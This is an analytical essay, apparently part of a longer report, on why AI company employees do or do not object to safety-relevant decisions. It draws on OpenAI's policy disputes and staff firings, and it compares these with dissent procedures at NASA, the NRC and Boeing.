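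Competition for top researchers peaked in 2025, before the incidents and the leaders' declarations. Bargaining power alone therefore cannot explain why objections surged in the summer of 2026, though it may explain why well-known employees could object openly and keep their jobs. Bargaining power also has limits. On October 1 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi interprets this as a warning about how much dissent the company will tolerate. The company said the three had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. If the allegation is true, the firings may have had little to do with dissent, but colleagues could still see them as a warning.

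The leaders' language may have made a smaller contribution. Anthropic has talked about safety since its founders started it in 2021, so such language can't by itself explain a rise in 2026. The change in September was bigger at companies that had talked less about safety, so if framing matters, objections should have grown most at those companies. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to check this. The apparent increase in objections could also partly reflect journalists' greater interest in the subject.

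Amodei's delay is a more useful case in one respect, because he wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted it. If that is right, framing a decision as a matter of safety can lead to a costly choice even without a recent incident. But Amodei is a chief executive, who does not need anyone's permission to object. He also made the decision after months of public warnings from his own staff that development was moving too fast, and we cannot tell from his essay how much those warnings influenced him.

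Companies could use their own review records to learn more about why staff object. If incidents drive objections, most should concern models with hacking abilities or weak test environments. If leaders' framing drives them, objections about unrelated dangers, such as biological weapons or harm to children, should also have increased after leaders changed their language. If bargaining power matters most, the increase should be concentrated among researchers who are hard to replace.

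Meta's risk reviewers, by contrast, could not slow the company down by threatening to leave, because software was about to take over most of their work. The current employee who told NPR that the automation plan was irresponsible spoke anonymously.

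## Company positions on regulation and politics

A manager who wants to shorten a test usually has to at least ask the people who run it what to drop. But the company doesn't have to ask them anything before opposing a law that would require the same test.

### Who writes the positions

At OpenAI, policy and strategy executives usually present the company's public positions. In January 2026 the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published proposals for candidates in the midterm elections. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reports that they included free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker of productivity gains. A biologist on the safety team would have had little professional reason to comment on either. In June, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) under the heading "Global Affairs", and two days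 later it published a policy agenda under the same heading (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether safety staff saw drafts of these documents, or whether anyone needed their agreement.

It makes sense for specialists to handle legislation, since few testers know much about constitutional law. But a policy memo can contain claims that testers are better able to judge. Suppose a company's policy team writes:

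> *Subject: position on the audit bill.* The bill would require an independent audit before each major release, adding three weeks and $2 million. It duplicates our own testing and conflicts with a proposal in another state. Chinese competitors would face no such delay. We plan to send a letter of opposition on Friday.

A tester may have no opinion on the other state's proposal or on Chinese competitors. But the memo's claim that an audit would duplicate the company's testing is about safety, and she may know that outside auditors would try attacks her team has never tried. She could easily miss the claim because the text around it is about costs and laws. Even if she notices it, she may feel that correcting one sentence does not entitle her to an opinion on the bill.

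It is also harder for a safety employee to say who would get hurt by the defeat of a bill than by a shorter test of one model, because the defeat affects future models at several companies.

### When the policy team is right

The policy team may have a good case, because fixed costs are much harder on small companies. A $2 million audit would take 20 percent of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 million, but only 0.01 percent at one that earns $20 billion. Unless the law exempts small companies, it could protect the largest developers from new competitors.

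State laws can also conflict. If one state requires companies to publish test results within two weeks, and another forbids publication until officials have finished a month-long security review, no company can obey both. More often, the laws only differ, and a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. A tester who hears complaints about conflicting laws could reasonably ask whether the laws are incompatible or just different.

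The argument about China is probably the hardest for a safety employee to assess. If a rule slows careful companies but not careless ones abroad, the careless ones may build the most powerful models first. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. A three-week delay would barely reduce a one-year lead but would use up most of a one-month lead.

A safety team that stays quiet may simply agree with these arguments.

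### OpenAI and its critics, 2024–2025

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill that August, arguing that it could slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, publicly urged the governor to sign it, but he vetoed it.

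These employees objected even though the company had presented the bill as a question about innovation and which government should make the rules. The bill's supporters had spent months describing it as protection against disasters, so OpenAI's staff had heard both frames, while readers of the turnaround memo see only one. A company's public positions are therefore a poor test of whether an efficiency frame keeps staff from objecting, because the company's opponents supply the safety frame.

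Some policy researchers left OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who led a team that worked on preparing the company and society for advanced AI, announced his departure in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024).

A year later, during a legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized it. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Lawyers normally handle subpoenas, but Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, saw more at stake than litigation. He wrote on X that this did not seem great and that, despite his senior job, he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

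Also in 2025, at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues that the team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, then wrote in a memo that OpenAI was more than a research institution. He argued that it should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, because it was putting AI into the world. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that anonymous sources told WIRED the company had grown more cautious about publishing work on harms such as job losses. They said it preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

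Kwon's argument is reasonable, since a company that causes a problem should help solve it. But it could also discourage an economist with no remedy to offer from raising evidence of job losses. The argument resembles the unspoken rule, described earlier, that nobody should raise an issue without solid data or a solution.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It formed in 2025 and campaigns against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna promised it $50 million.

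Brockman explained his political donations in a December post quoted by Business Insider (2026), writing that the country should develop AI responsibly and "remain globally competitive". *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page that urges politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, criticizes the group's use of the competition theme, citing a WIRED report that the group paid TikTok influencers to stoke fear of an AI race with China.

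One of the group's targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and was running for Congress. The two largest AI political networks, Leading the Future and Public First, together spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. Bores lost his primary in June.

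Some OpenAI researchers criticized the group openly, and others gave money to its opponents. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that by July, seven current employees had donated more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules for the leading AI companies. This was less than 1 percent of the $25 million that Brockman had yet to give, so it mattered more as a public sign of disagreement than as a way to offset his donations.

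OpenAI tried to separate itself from the dispute in its June statement, which said that Brockman was acting in a personal capacity and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The company added that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that employees were free to take part in politics as private citizens. This position protects both critics and donors, but it also makes Brockman's donations harder to challenge at work, because managers are not responsible for donations that have nothing to do with the company.

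The complaints continued, and at the end of September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026) quotes the phrase "So much of a distraction". If distraction was his main reason, the critics succeeded by making the donation too much of a distraction, and may not have persuaded him that it was wrong.

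Drawing on internal Slack messages, Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff with making Brockman back down. But he was also under pressure from outside the company. More than 50 organizations joined the campaign against Leading the Future, and Yildirim describes an intense backlash. In late October, the Taiwanese news site cnyes reported a $25 million donation from the Brockmans in *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. Their first gift was the same size, so the report may refer to that one. If the donation was new, the employees' victory did not last.

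The group had plenty of money either way. Bot Mutiny reports that it still had $34 million in cash in late October.

### Why OpenAI changed its mind on two bills

In 2026 OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California that called for independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped change the company's position on regulation, while a spokesperson attributed the change to the speed of progress in the company's technology.

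These explanations overlap because executives learn what a model can do largely from the researchers who build and test it. If a researcher tells an executive that a new model can break into other companies' systems, and the executive then decides to support audits, the researcher's and the spokesperson's accounts of the decision could both be accurate.

People close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to public anger and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Some regulation had come to look inevitable, so companies tried to shape it in their favor. Late support for the California bill fits this explanation, because a company gains little by opposing a bill that is about to pass. The critic jeanne-s argues that OpenAI has long asked for regulation in general while opposing binding rules. On that view, its support for two state bills might be a change of tactics.

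A source close to the Trump administration gave the employees' account some support, complaining to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The source had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, but may have blamed them to press executives to overrule them. A White House official, by contrast, called OpenAI an incredible partner.

OpenAI's records could help distinguish between these explanations. If its lobbyists drafted a letter of support soon after a safety incident, before staff had complained about the bill, that would support the company's explanation. The employees' explanation would be more plausible if executives changed an existing draft after researchers objected to it.

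### A petition that bosses could sign

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter on slowing AI mentioned earlier. They warned that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

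Companies often cite foreign rivals as a reason to avoid regulation. The petition's signers accept that no company or country wants to slow down alone, but conclude that governments should make it possible to slow down together. A tester who wanted to answer the policy team's memo could make the same argument instead of arguing about how fast Chinese companies are.

The request was mild, since the signers did not demand an immediate slowdown or criticize any employer. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the petition, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Three former employees wrote in an October letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

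Meta is a better test of dissent. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed this approach the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralizing regulation were more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). But Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, the kind of employee a company would least like to lose, had signed.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signature list from the day of publication, lists 1,134 signers, of whom 267 (24 percent) withheld their names. They did so even though the request was mild and senior colleagues had signed. Some may have feared their employers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers on the internet.

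For a rough comparison, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote a letter in 2024 criticizing confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns, and six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. Those 13 had more to fear than the 2026 group because they were so few and criticized the companies directly, though the smaller share of anonymous names in 2026 may also mean that people had become less afraid.

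### Three dismissals at OpenAI

News of the three dismissals broke on October 1, 2026, the day after news of Brockman's reversal. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were all safety staff and had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Wang, a program manager, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

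OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, but did not disclose what each person had done. Some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Such details could help an attacker, so a company has a legitimate reason to keep them from outsiders.

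The three responded a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny having worked with outsiders beyond what their jobs required:

- Korbak writes separately that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still developing its rules for such investigations at the time.
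- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which means that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch misbehavior. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had granted her that access for recruiting, she explains, and had not removed it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

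They also deny leaking information to the press about the design of OpenAI's latest models. Balesni believes that the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, and both sides have reason to describe events in their own favor.

The dispute is partly about whether to frame the dismissals as a matter of information handling or of safety. Colleagues have little standing to object to dismissals over information handling, which are a matter for security and human resources, but every member of the safety team has a stake in dismissals over safety. The same conduct could fit both descriptions. For example, a researcher who briefs an outside auditor is handling sensitive information in order to make a model safer.

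The dismissals could discourage others even if OpenAI was right about all three. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal a month earlier can now get someone fired, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Cautious employees who do not know where the line is may stop having conversations that the company would have allowed. Korbak and colleagues also ask OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would help whichever account is true.

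They also say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They are not neutral, but they may well know what those colleagues think. OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave Axios anonymous warnings in November, which suggests that the dismissals did not silence everyone. But the warnings cannot show how many people would have used their names without the dismissals.

### What bargaining power explains

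Top researchers can use their bargaining power to influence decisions largely outside their official duties. Curi reports that they complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the company clashed with senior administration officials in 2026. She does not describe what they did, so it is unclear whether they changed the terms or only made the talks harder.

The loudest objectors may tell us little about how framing affects other employees, because they may have less to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a famous researcher values stopping a bad policy at 100 points. Objecting gives her a 5 percent chance of stopping it, which is worth 5 points on average. It also gives her a 1 percent chance of losing her job, but she could find another within days, so she would lose only 50 points, or 0.5 on average. She therefore gains 4.5 points by objecting. If presenting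 the policy as a matter of efficiency makes it seem half as harmful, she still gains 2 points, so she still has reason to object.

A junior tester has only a 0.5 percent chance of stopping the policy, so objecting has an expected benefit of 0.5 points if she sees the full harm and 0.25 points if the frame halves the harm she sees. If she objects alone, she has a 5 percent chance of losing a job worth 200 points to her, an expected loss of 10 points, so she stays quiet under either frame. Signing a petition that her bosses have signed would cut her chance of losing the job to 0.15 percent and her expected loss to 0.3 points. She would then sign if she saw the full harm, but not if the frame had halved it.

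In this example, framing changes whether people object only when their reasons for and against objecting are nearly equal. The famous researcher objects under either framing, so her objection is not evidence that framing is harmless. The junior tester's silence when she would have to object alone is likewise not evidence that framing matters.

Real employees do not calculate like this, and Achiam objected even though he thought he might be risking his career. Bargaining power also seems to protect some kinds of conduct better than others. OpenAI let Korbak, Wang and Balesni post about AI safety for weeks, and Jacob Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic publicly endorsed his criticisms after he resigned. But Korbak lost his job once OpenAI accused him of mishandling information, even though he had scarce expertise and had helped write the company's safety strategy.

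Much less is known about less powerful staff. Some presumably signed the petition, by name or anonymously. Brundage and the economists who left had expertise in policy and economics, which AI companies can probably replace more easily than expertise in training models. They may have found it easier to leave than to change the company's position, but they are too few to establish a pattern. Recruiters, customer support workers and contractors hardly appear in the coverage.

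### Objections that came after the decision

Most of the open objections came after a company or its president had already acted.

| Decision | Open objection | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047 | Employees of several companies back the bill | After OpenAI's letter, before the veto |
| OpenAI subpoenas nonprofits | Achiam criticizes it on X | After the subpoenas became public |
| Brockman funds Leading the Future | Researchers criticize the group, and some staff fund a rival | After the first $25 million, before a second |

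This pattern partly reflects what outsiders can see. An employee who talks a lobbyist out of sending a bad letter leaves no trace, so the public record mostly contains arguments that employees lost or had to continue in public. The two state bills may be exceptions, if researchers did push OpenAI toward supporting them.

A company's framing may suppress objections more easily before a position is public. While the policy team is still drafting, an employee may have only its memo to go on. Once the position is public, journalists and critics describe what it might do to people, and employees no longer depend on the company's framing. Presenting a position as a matter of efficiency could therefore prevent an early objection without preventing a public one later, and the public record would look much as it does now.

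OpenAI's June statement shows how little time employees can have to object before the company adopts a position. Lovely reports that Kwon gave employees a preview on June 1, and the company published the statement the same day. Some employees may have seen earlier drafts, but anyone who first read it in the preview had at most a few hours to object.

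## Procedures that force the safety question to be asked

An organization can require managers to ask particular people whether a decision is safe, however the decision is described, rather than wait for somebody to object. NASA, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Boeing have tried versions of this, and all three have had trouble making it work.

### NASA: engineers the program does not pay

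NASA (2013) traces its system of technical authorities, and its protection of dissenting opinions, to the Columbia accident investigation. A technical authority is an engineer, safety specialist or medical officer who oversees a program without depending on its budget. According to NASA's project management handbook (NASA, 2024), program managers need a technical authority's formal agreement to any safety risk that remains after engineers have done what they can to reduce it. If the risk is to people, those people or their representatives must also consent.

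Requiring agreement from someone who isn't responsible for the launch date helps mainly with noticing risks, because that person has to look at them. But somebody must first recognize that a decision involves safety. A manager who sees foam strikes as a maintenance problem, as shuttle managers did, may not think anyone else needs to agree.

NASA also has a procedure called formal dissent, which any team member can start:

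1. The dissenter gives reasons, judges that the issue is important enough for higher managers to decide, and asks for a record of the dissent.
2. If there is time, the dissenter and the decision maker write a joint document with the facts they agree on, both positions and what each recommends.
3. They send it to managers at least two levels above the original decision.
4. Those managers record their answer. A dissenter who disagrees with it can appeal, if necessary all the way to NASA's administrator.

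The joint document helps the objection get heard, since a manager can't pass on a milder version of it. It would have given Rodney Rocha, the Columbia engineer who did not want to bypass his superiors, an official way to reach them. But he would still have had to start the process himself. A program manager may also go ahead "at risk" while the dissent is pending, as long as more senior managers know.

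The procedure got a serious test in 2006, when NASA was preparing shuttle mission STS-121. Chief engineer Chris Scolese and chief safety officer Bryan O'Connor wanted to redesign part of the fuel tank before the launch because foam could still break off. The launch form had no space for disagreement, so they crossed out "concurrence" and wrote in their objections. Administrator Michael Griffin heard both sides and approved the launch, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely.

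The safe return does not prove Griffin right, because even with a one in twenty chance of disaster, the mission would have succeeded 95 percent of the time. But he knew about the disagreement when he decided, whereas the officials who approved the Challenger launch did not know that the contractor's engineers still opposed it. Scolese and O'Connor were among the agency's most senior engineers, and even Scolese recalled, "It wasn't easy being the only one to say no."

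### Starliner: independent experts who felt ignored

In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts could come home in it. The official investigation, quoted in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), found that technical authorities and others felt managers undervalued or ignored their input. People thought the program's leaders had already made up their minds, and some stopped arguing. One interviewee recalled people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

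According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some people involved also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. So a program can shift the burden of proof even onto experts it does not pay. Administrator Jared Isaacman admitted in a NASA statement (2026) that the goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

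Still, the astronauts stayed on the station, and the capsule landed without them. Another thruster failed during the descent, and if the last backup had failed too, a crew on board would have died. Before deciding to keep the astronauts on the station, NASA's managers analyzed the data further, but only after people outside the program's leadership intervened. The technical authorities may deserve some credit, though the investigation does not establish what would have happened without them.

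Funding experts from outside a program protects them from that program's budget decisions, but the agency's own budget can still weaken them. NASA's safety advisory panel has warned that staff losses, leadership changes and uncertain funding threaten effective oversight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

### Written dissent at the nuclear regulator

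The NRC has two formal procedures for staff who disagree with it.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees who help write or review a document | Any employee or contractor |
| When | Before the agency issues the document | After the agency has taken a position |
| Who responds | Managers responsible for the document | A review panel, then a senior manager |
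| Use | At most about 25 a year, 2007–2019 | Two or three a year, 2004–2014 |

The NRC's non-concurrence process does more to prevent silence than its differing professional opinion process, because it asks each reviewer to sign the document. A reviewer with doubts must either sign or refuse. Tenbrunsel and Messick pointed out that people tend to find harmful omissions more acceptable than harmful acts, and the signature turns failing to object into an act. Filing a differing professional opinion takes much more initiative, which may be one reason so few people do it.

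The agency's own assessments were fairly positive. NRC (2014) reported that of the 28 differing opinions staff had filed since 2004, 24 had led to a decision and one had been withdrawn. The figures do not show how often the dissenters won. In an agency-wide survey, 15 percent of employees said they would be unwilling to use the process. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* called non-concurrence "a valuable tool" that generally worked as intended, but found room for improvement.

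People who had used the procedures were less positive. In a survey covered by Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), users of non-concurrence described reprisals. An NRC spokesman replied that not all formal objections end badly, citing a division chief who had filed one. Renee Pedersen, who had managed both programs for years, wrote a 100-page study of reprisals that the agency circulated in January 2018, according to Lochbaum's *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018). Utility Dive reports that everyone who responded to a 2016 survey of people who had used the differing-opinion program felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement.

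With two or three filings a year, "everyone" was probably a handful of people, and someone who has lost an argument may see a later disappointment as punishment. But the survey of the whole agency is weak evidence too, because nearly all the employees who said they were willing to use the process had never tried it. Dissenters get a written answer under these procedures, but their colleagues may not forgive them for dissenting.

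These procedures also take time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) recommended that the NRC handle differing opinions faster, match the effort to the safety stakes, and create "off-ramps" so that disputes can end without going to senior managers. Some disputes surely should end quickly, but this recommendation frames dissent itself in terms of efficiency, and an off-ramp could become a polite way of getting people to withdraw. The NRC could guard against this by letting only the dissenter choose the off-ramp and by keeping the written objection either way.

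### Boeing: certifying for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes more than 1,000 people at Boeing to do some of its work, such as approving designs, witnessing tests and inspecting parts. They decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design or part meets the agency's rules, but Boeing pays them. The arrangement ensures that a qualified person asks whether a design complies, but it works only if that person can say no without putting their job at risk.

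After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered a review by an expert panel, which held more than 250 interviews and published its conclusions in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel found that Boeing had reorganized the unit whose engineers work for the FAA in ways that reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Some engineers had new supervisors only "on paper" and kept reporting to their old ones. The company supervisors who set the engineers' pay also took part in the yearly audit of their work for the FAA.

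FAA employees said the regulator's managers had also sometimes overruled these engineers, and the FAA team overseeing them, by making agreements with Boeing without consulting either group.

Boeing's reporting channels had a similar weakness. A manager could investigate a safety report from within his own chain of command. Employees were unsure which reporting system to use and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone tracked the concerns managers heard or resolved them systematically. Employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome.

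The finding closest to the turnaround memo is that Boeing had detailed procedures for evaluating the safety of product decisions, but none for working out which business decisions affect safety. Changing a part would therefore trigger a safety evaluation, but cutting the number of inspectors might not.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A month later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's processes were not effective. The inspector general has since opened another audit of the FAA's oversight, and the FAA has been giving Boeing back more authority to certify its own work, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector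 General Opens Audit* (2026).

### Assigned critics and real ones

A manager who wants criticism can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Then at least one person is sure to speak, and nobody can blame her for it.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether appointing a devil's advocate makes the rest of the group think. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favored a low amount and learned that two others agreed. A fourth person argued for a high amount, in some groups out of conviction and in others because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both kinds of group.

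*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) summarizes a finding that participants who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view. In the paper's own experiment, which measured the number and quality of participants' solutions, a real dissenter helped more than a devil's advocate, even one known to believe the assigned position. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*).

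Assigned critics can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups had a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two plans based on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions.

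Real disagreement can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had different information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all started by favoring the same inferior candidate hardly ever succeeded. Groups that started divided did better, even if nobody had favored the best candidate.

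None of these groups was deciding about a danger, and no one's career was at stake. But the results suggest that the manager who wants to cut testing should look for a tester who actually opposes the cut before asking a supporter to argue against it. He could find one by having everyone write down a preference before the meeting, when they don't yet know who agrees with them.

### Imagined failures and safety cases

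A premortem may turn up problems even when nobody opposes the plan. In this exercise, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, the manager tells the team to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. Everyone privately writes down why. They then take turns reading out one reason each until they have read them all, and the manager revises the plan.

The exercise helps people notice dangers, because thinking of them is the task, and speak up about them, because naming one seems cooperative. A tester could write that the one-week test failed to reveal that a model would help with a weapon, without first proving that the test would miss this. However, experiments on the method have mostly measured how many reasons people think of and how confident they remain in a plan, so they do not show that it prevents accidents. A manager can also collect many reasons without changing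 the plan.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. They state a claim, such as "one week of testing is enough", break it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. For example, they would have to show that each test they plan to drop is a duplicate of another test. A reviewer then looks for gaps. The turnaround memo's statement that "some tests overlap" would fail this review because it doesn't specify which tests.

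But people who need a particular conclusion will look for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe to operate. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because Nimrods had flown for decades, and so had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

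### Who can stop a release at an AI company

AI companies' safety frameworks differ in who can block a release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. A safety committee of the board can overturn their decision, and OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release. Anthropic's October 2024 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to judge, before release, whether the safety case for a dangerous capability was adequate.

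Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked on revisions since then, so the details may have changed, but in these versions the testers themselves could not stop a release. At NASA, by contrast, a program manager who wants to accept a safety risk must get the agreement of someone outside the program or take the dispute to a higher level.

The published frameworks focus on who decides and contain little about recording individual disagreement. A board committee can act only on what it is told. Suppose seven of nine advisers support a release and two think a test was too weak. If the committee receives only "the group recommends release", it has no reason to ask about the test. A company could adopt NASA's joint document without giving testers a veto, and the committee would at least know what worried the two advisers.

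### The turnaround memo with a safety check

Suppose the invented AI company adopts a rule that every efficiency proposal must state which safety check it removes, who assessed the loss and who disagreed. The manager's memo might now read:

> *Subject: evaluation turnaround.* I propose to cut pre-release testing from 28 days to 7, starting with the next model. *Safety checks removed:* This would remove nine tests. Six duplicate other tests and take 12 days. Three have no substitute and take 9 days, including the long-conversation test for biological weapons advice. *Who assessed the loss:* Two testers who do not report to me assessed it. Last year we found ten serious problems before release, and two showed up only in the three tests that have no substitute. *Who disagreed:* I asked all eight testers, and two would keep the long-conversation test. I have attached their reasons in their own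 words.

The manager still makes the case for speed, and the subject line is the same. But readers can now see that 12 of the 21 days come from real duplication. The company could drop those six tests, finish in 16 days and keep every test that found a problem last year. Neither original memo included this option, because one did not mention danger and the other did not mention duplication.

The memo now has a place for the biologist's objection, so she no longer seems to be changing the subject when she raises it. She also doesn't have to volunteer it, because the manager has to ask.

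In the earlier invented example, an efficiency frame lowered the chances of noticing, speaking and being heard to 0.5 each, so only 12.5 percent of concerns got through. If the rule raised noticing to 0.9 and speaking to 0.8, 36 percent would get through (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), almost as many as the 38 percent under the safety frame. Being heard would then be the weakest step, which the memo cannot fix. Somebody other than the manager would need the power to refuse the cut, or at least to escalate it.

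A manager could get around the rule by writing "none" under the checks removed. GM's engineers might have done so in good faith in 2005, since they thought a stall was only an inconvenience. The rule should therefore apply to every efficiency proposal, even those that seem unrelated to safety, and someone outside the manager's team should check a random sample of the "none" answers. Managers could also split one large cut into five small ones, so the assessors need to see the running total of cuts.

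### Would it become box-ticking?

Any such rule could become a formality. Boeing measured its safety training by how many employees completed it, without testing what they had learned, and required executives to complete it as part of their long-term incentive plan. Forms can also make disagreement harder if they have no space for it, as Scolese and O'Connor found with theirs. If managers paste "no significant loss" into every proposal, the company may be worse off than it was without the rule, because readers will assume that somebody checked.

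Answering the memo's questions by rote is harder than ticking a box marked "safety considered". The answers must include names, numbers and tests, and a colleague can discover that an answer is false. If someone writes in the memo that all eight testers had the chance to disagree, any of the eight can contradict it.

The company can also look for patterns in the answers. Suppose that about one in five of its efficiency proposals removes something useful. The chance that 15 in a row remove nothing useful is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 percent. A department that has written "none" 15 times in a row may just be lucky, but an auditor should look at its proposals first. More directly, the company can occasionally submit a fictitious proposal to drop a test that recently found a serious problem, and see whether the assessors notice.

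The paperwork also takes time. If each of 200 proposals a year took three hours to assess, the company would spend 600 hours, about a third of one employee's working year. That seems reasonable for a company that tests AI models for weapons risks, but people will resent it if most of the time goes on proposals with little bearing on safety, such as changing the coffee supplier. A one-line answer should be enough for those.

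Assessors may also become too cautious and start to defend every test. Because they signed the statement of what would be lost, they can expect blame if a dropped test would have caught a problem, but nobody will blame them for three wasted weeks. The company can check whether a test that has never found a problem is worth keeping by running it on a model in which it has deliberately planted the flaw the test is supposed to catch.

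## Reporting channels and legal protection

A tester whose manager ignores her concern can often take it to someone else. Many companies have a hotline or a compliance office, and some laws forbid employers from punishing people who report dangers or violations. But a hotline doesn't help a tester who has read the turnaround memo as a question about scheduling, because she doesn't think she has anything to report.

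In the earlier example with invented numbers, 12.5 percent of concerns got through under an efficiency frame. A hotline that got everyone who noticed the problem to speak would raise this to 25 percent, but the half of testers who did not notice it would still have nothing to report.

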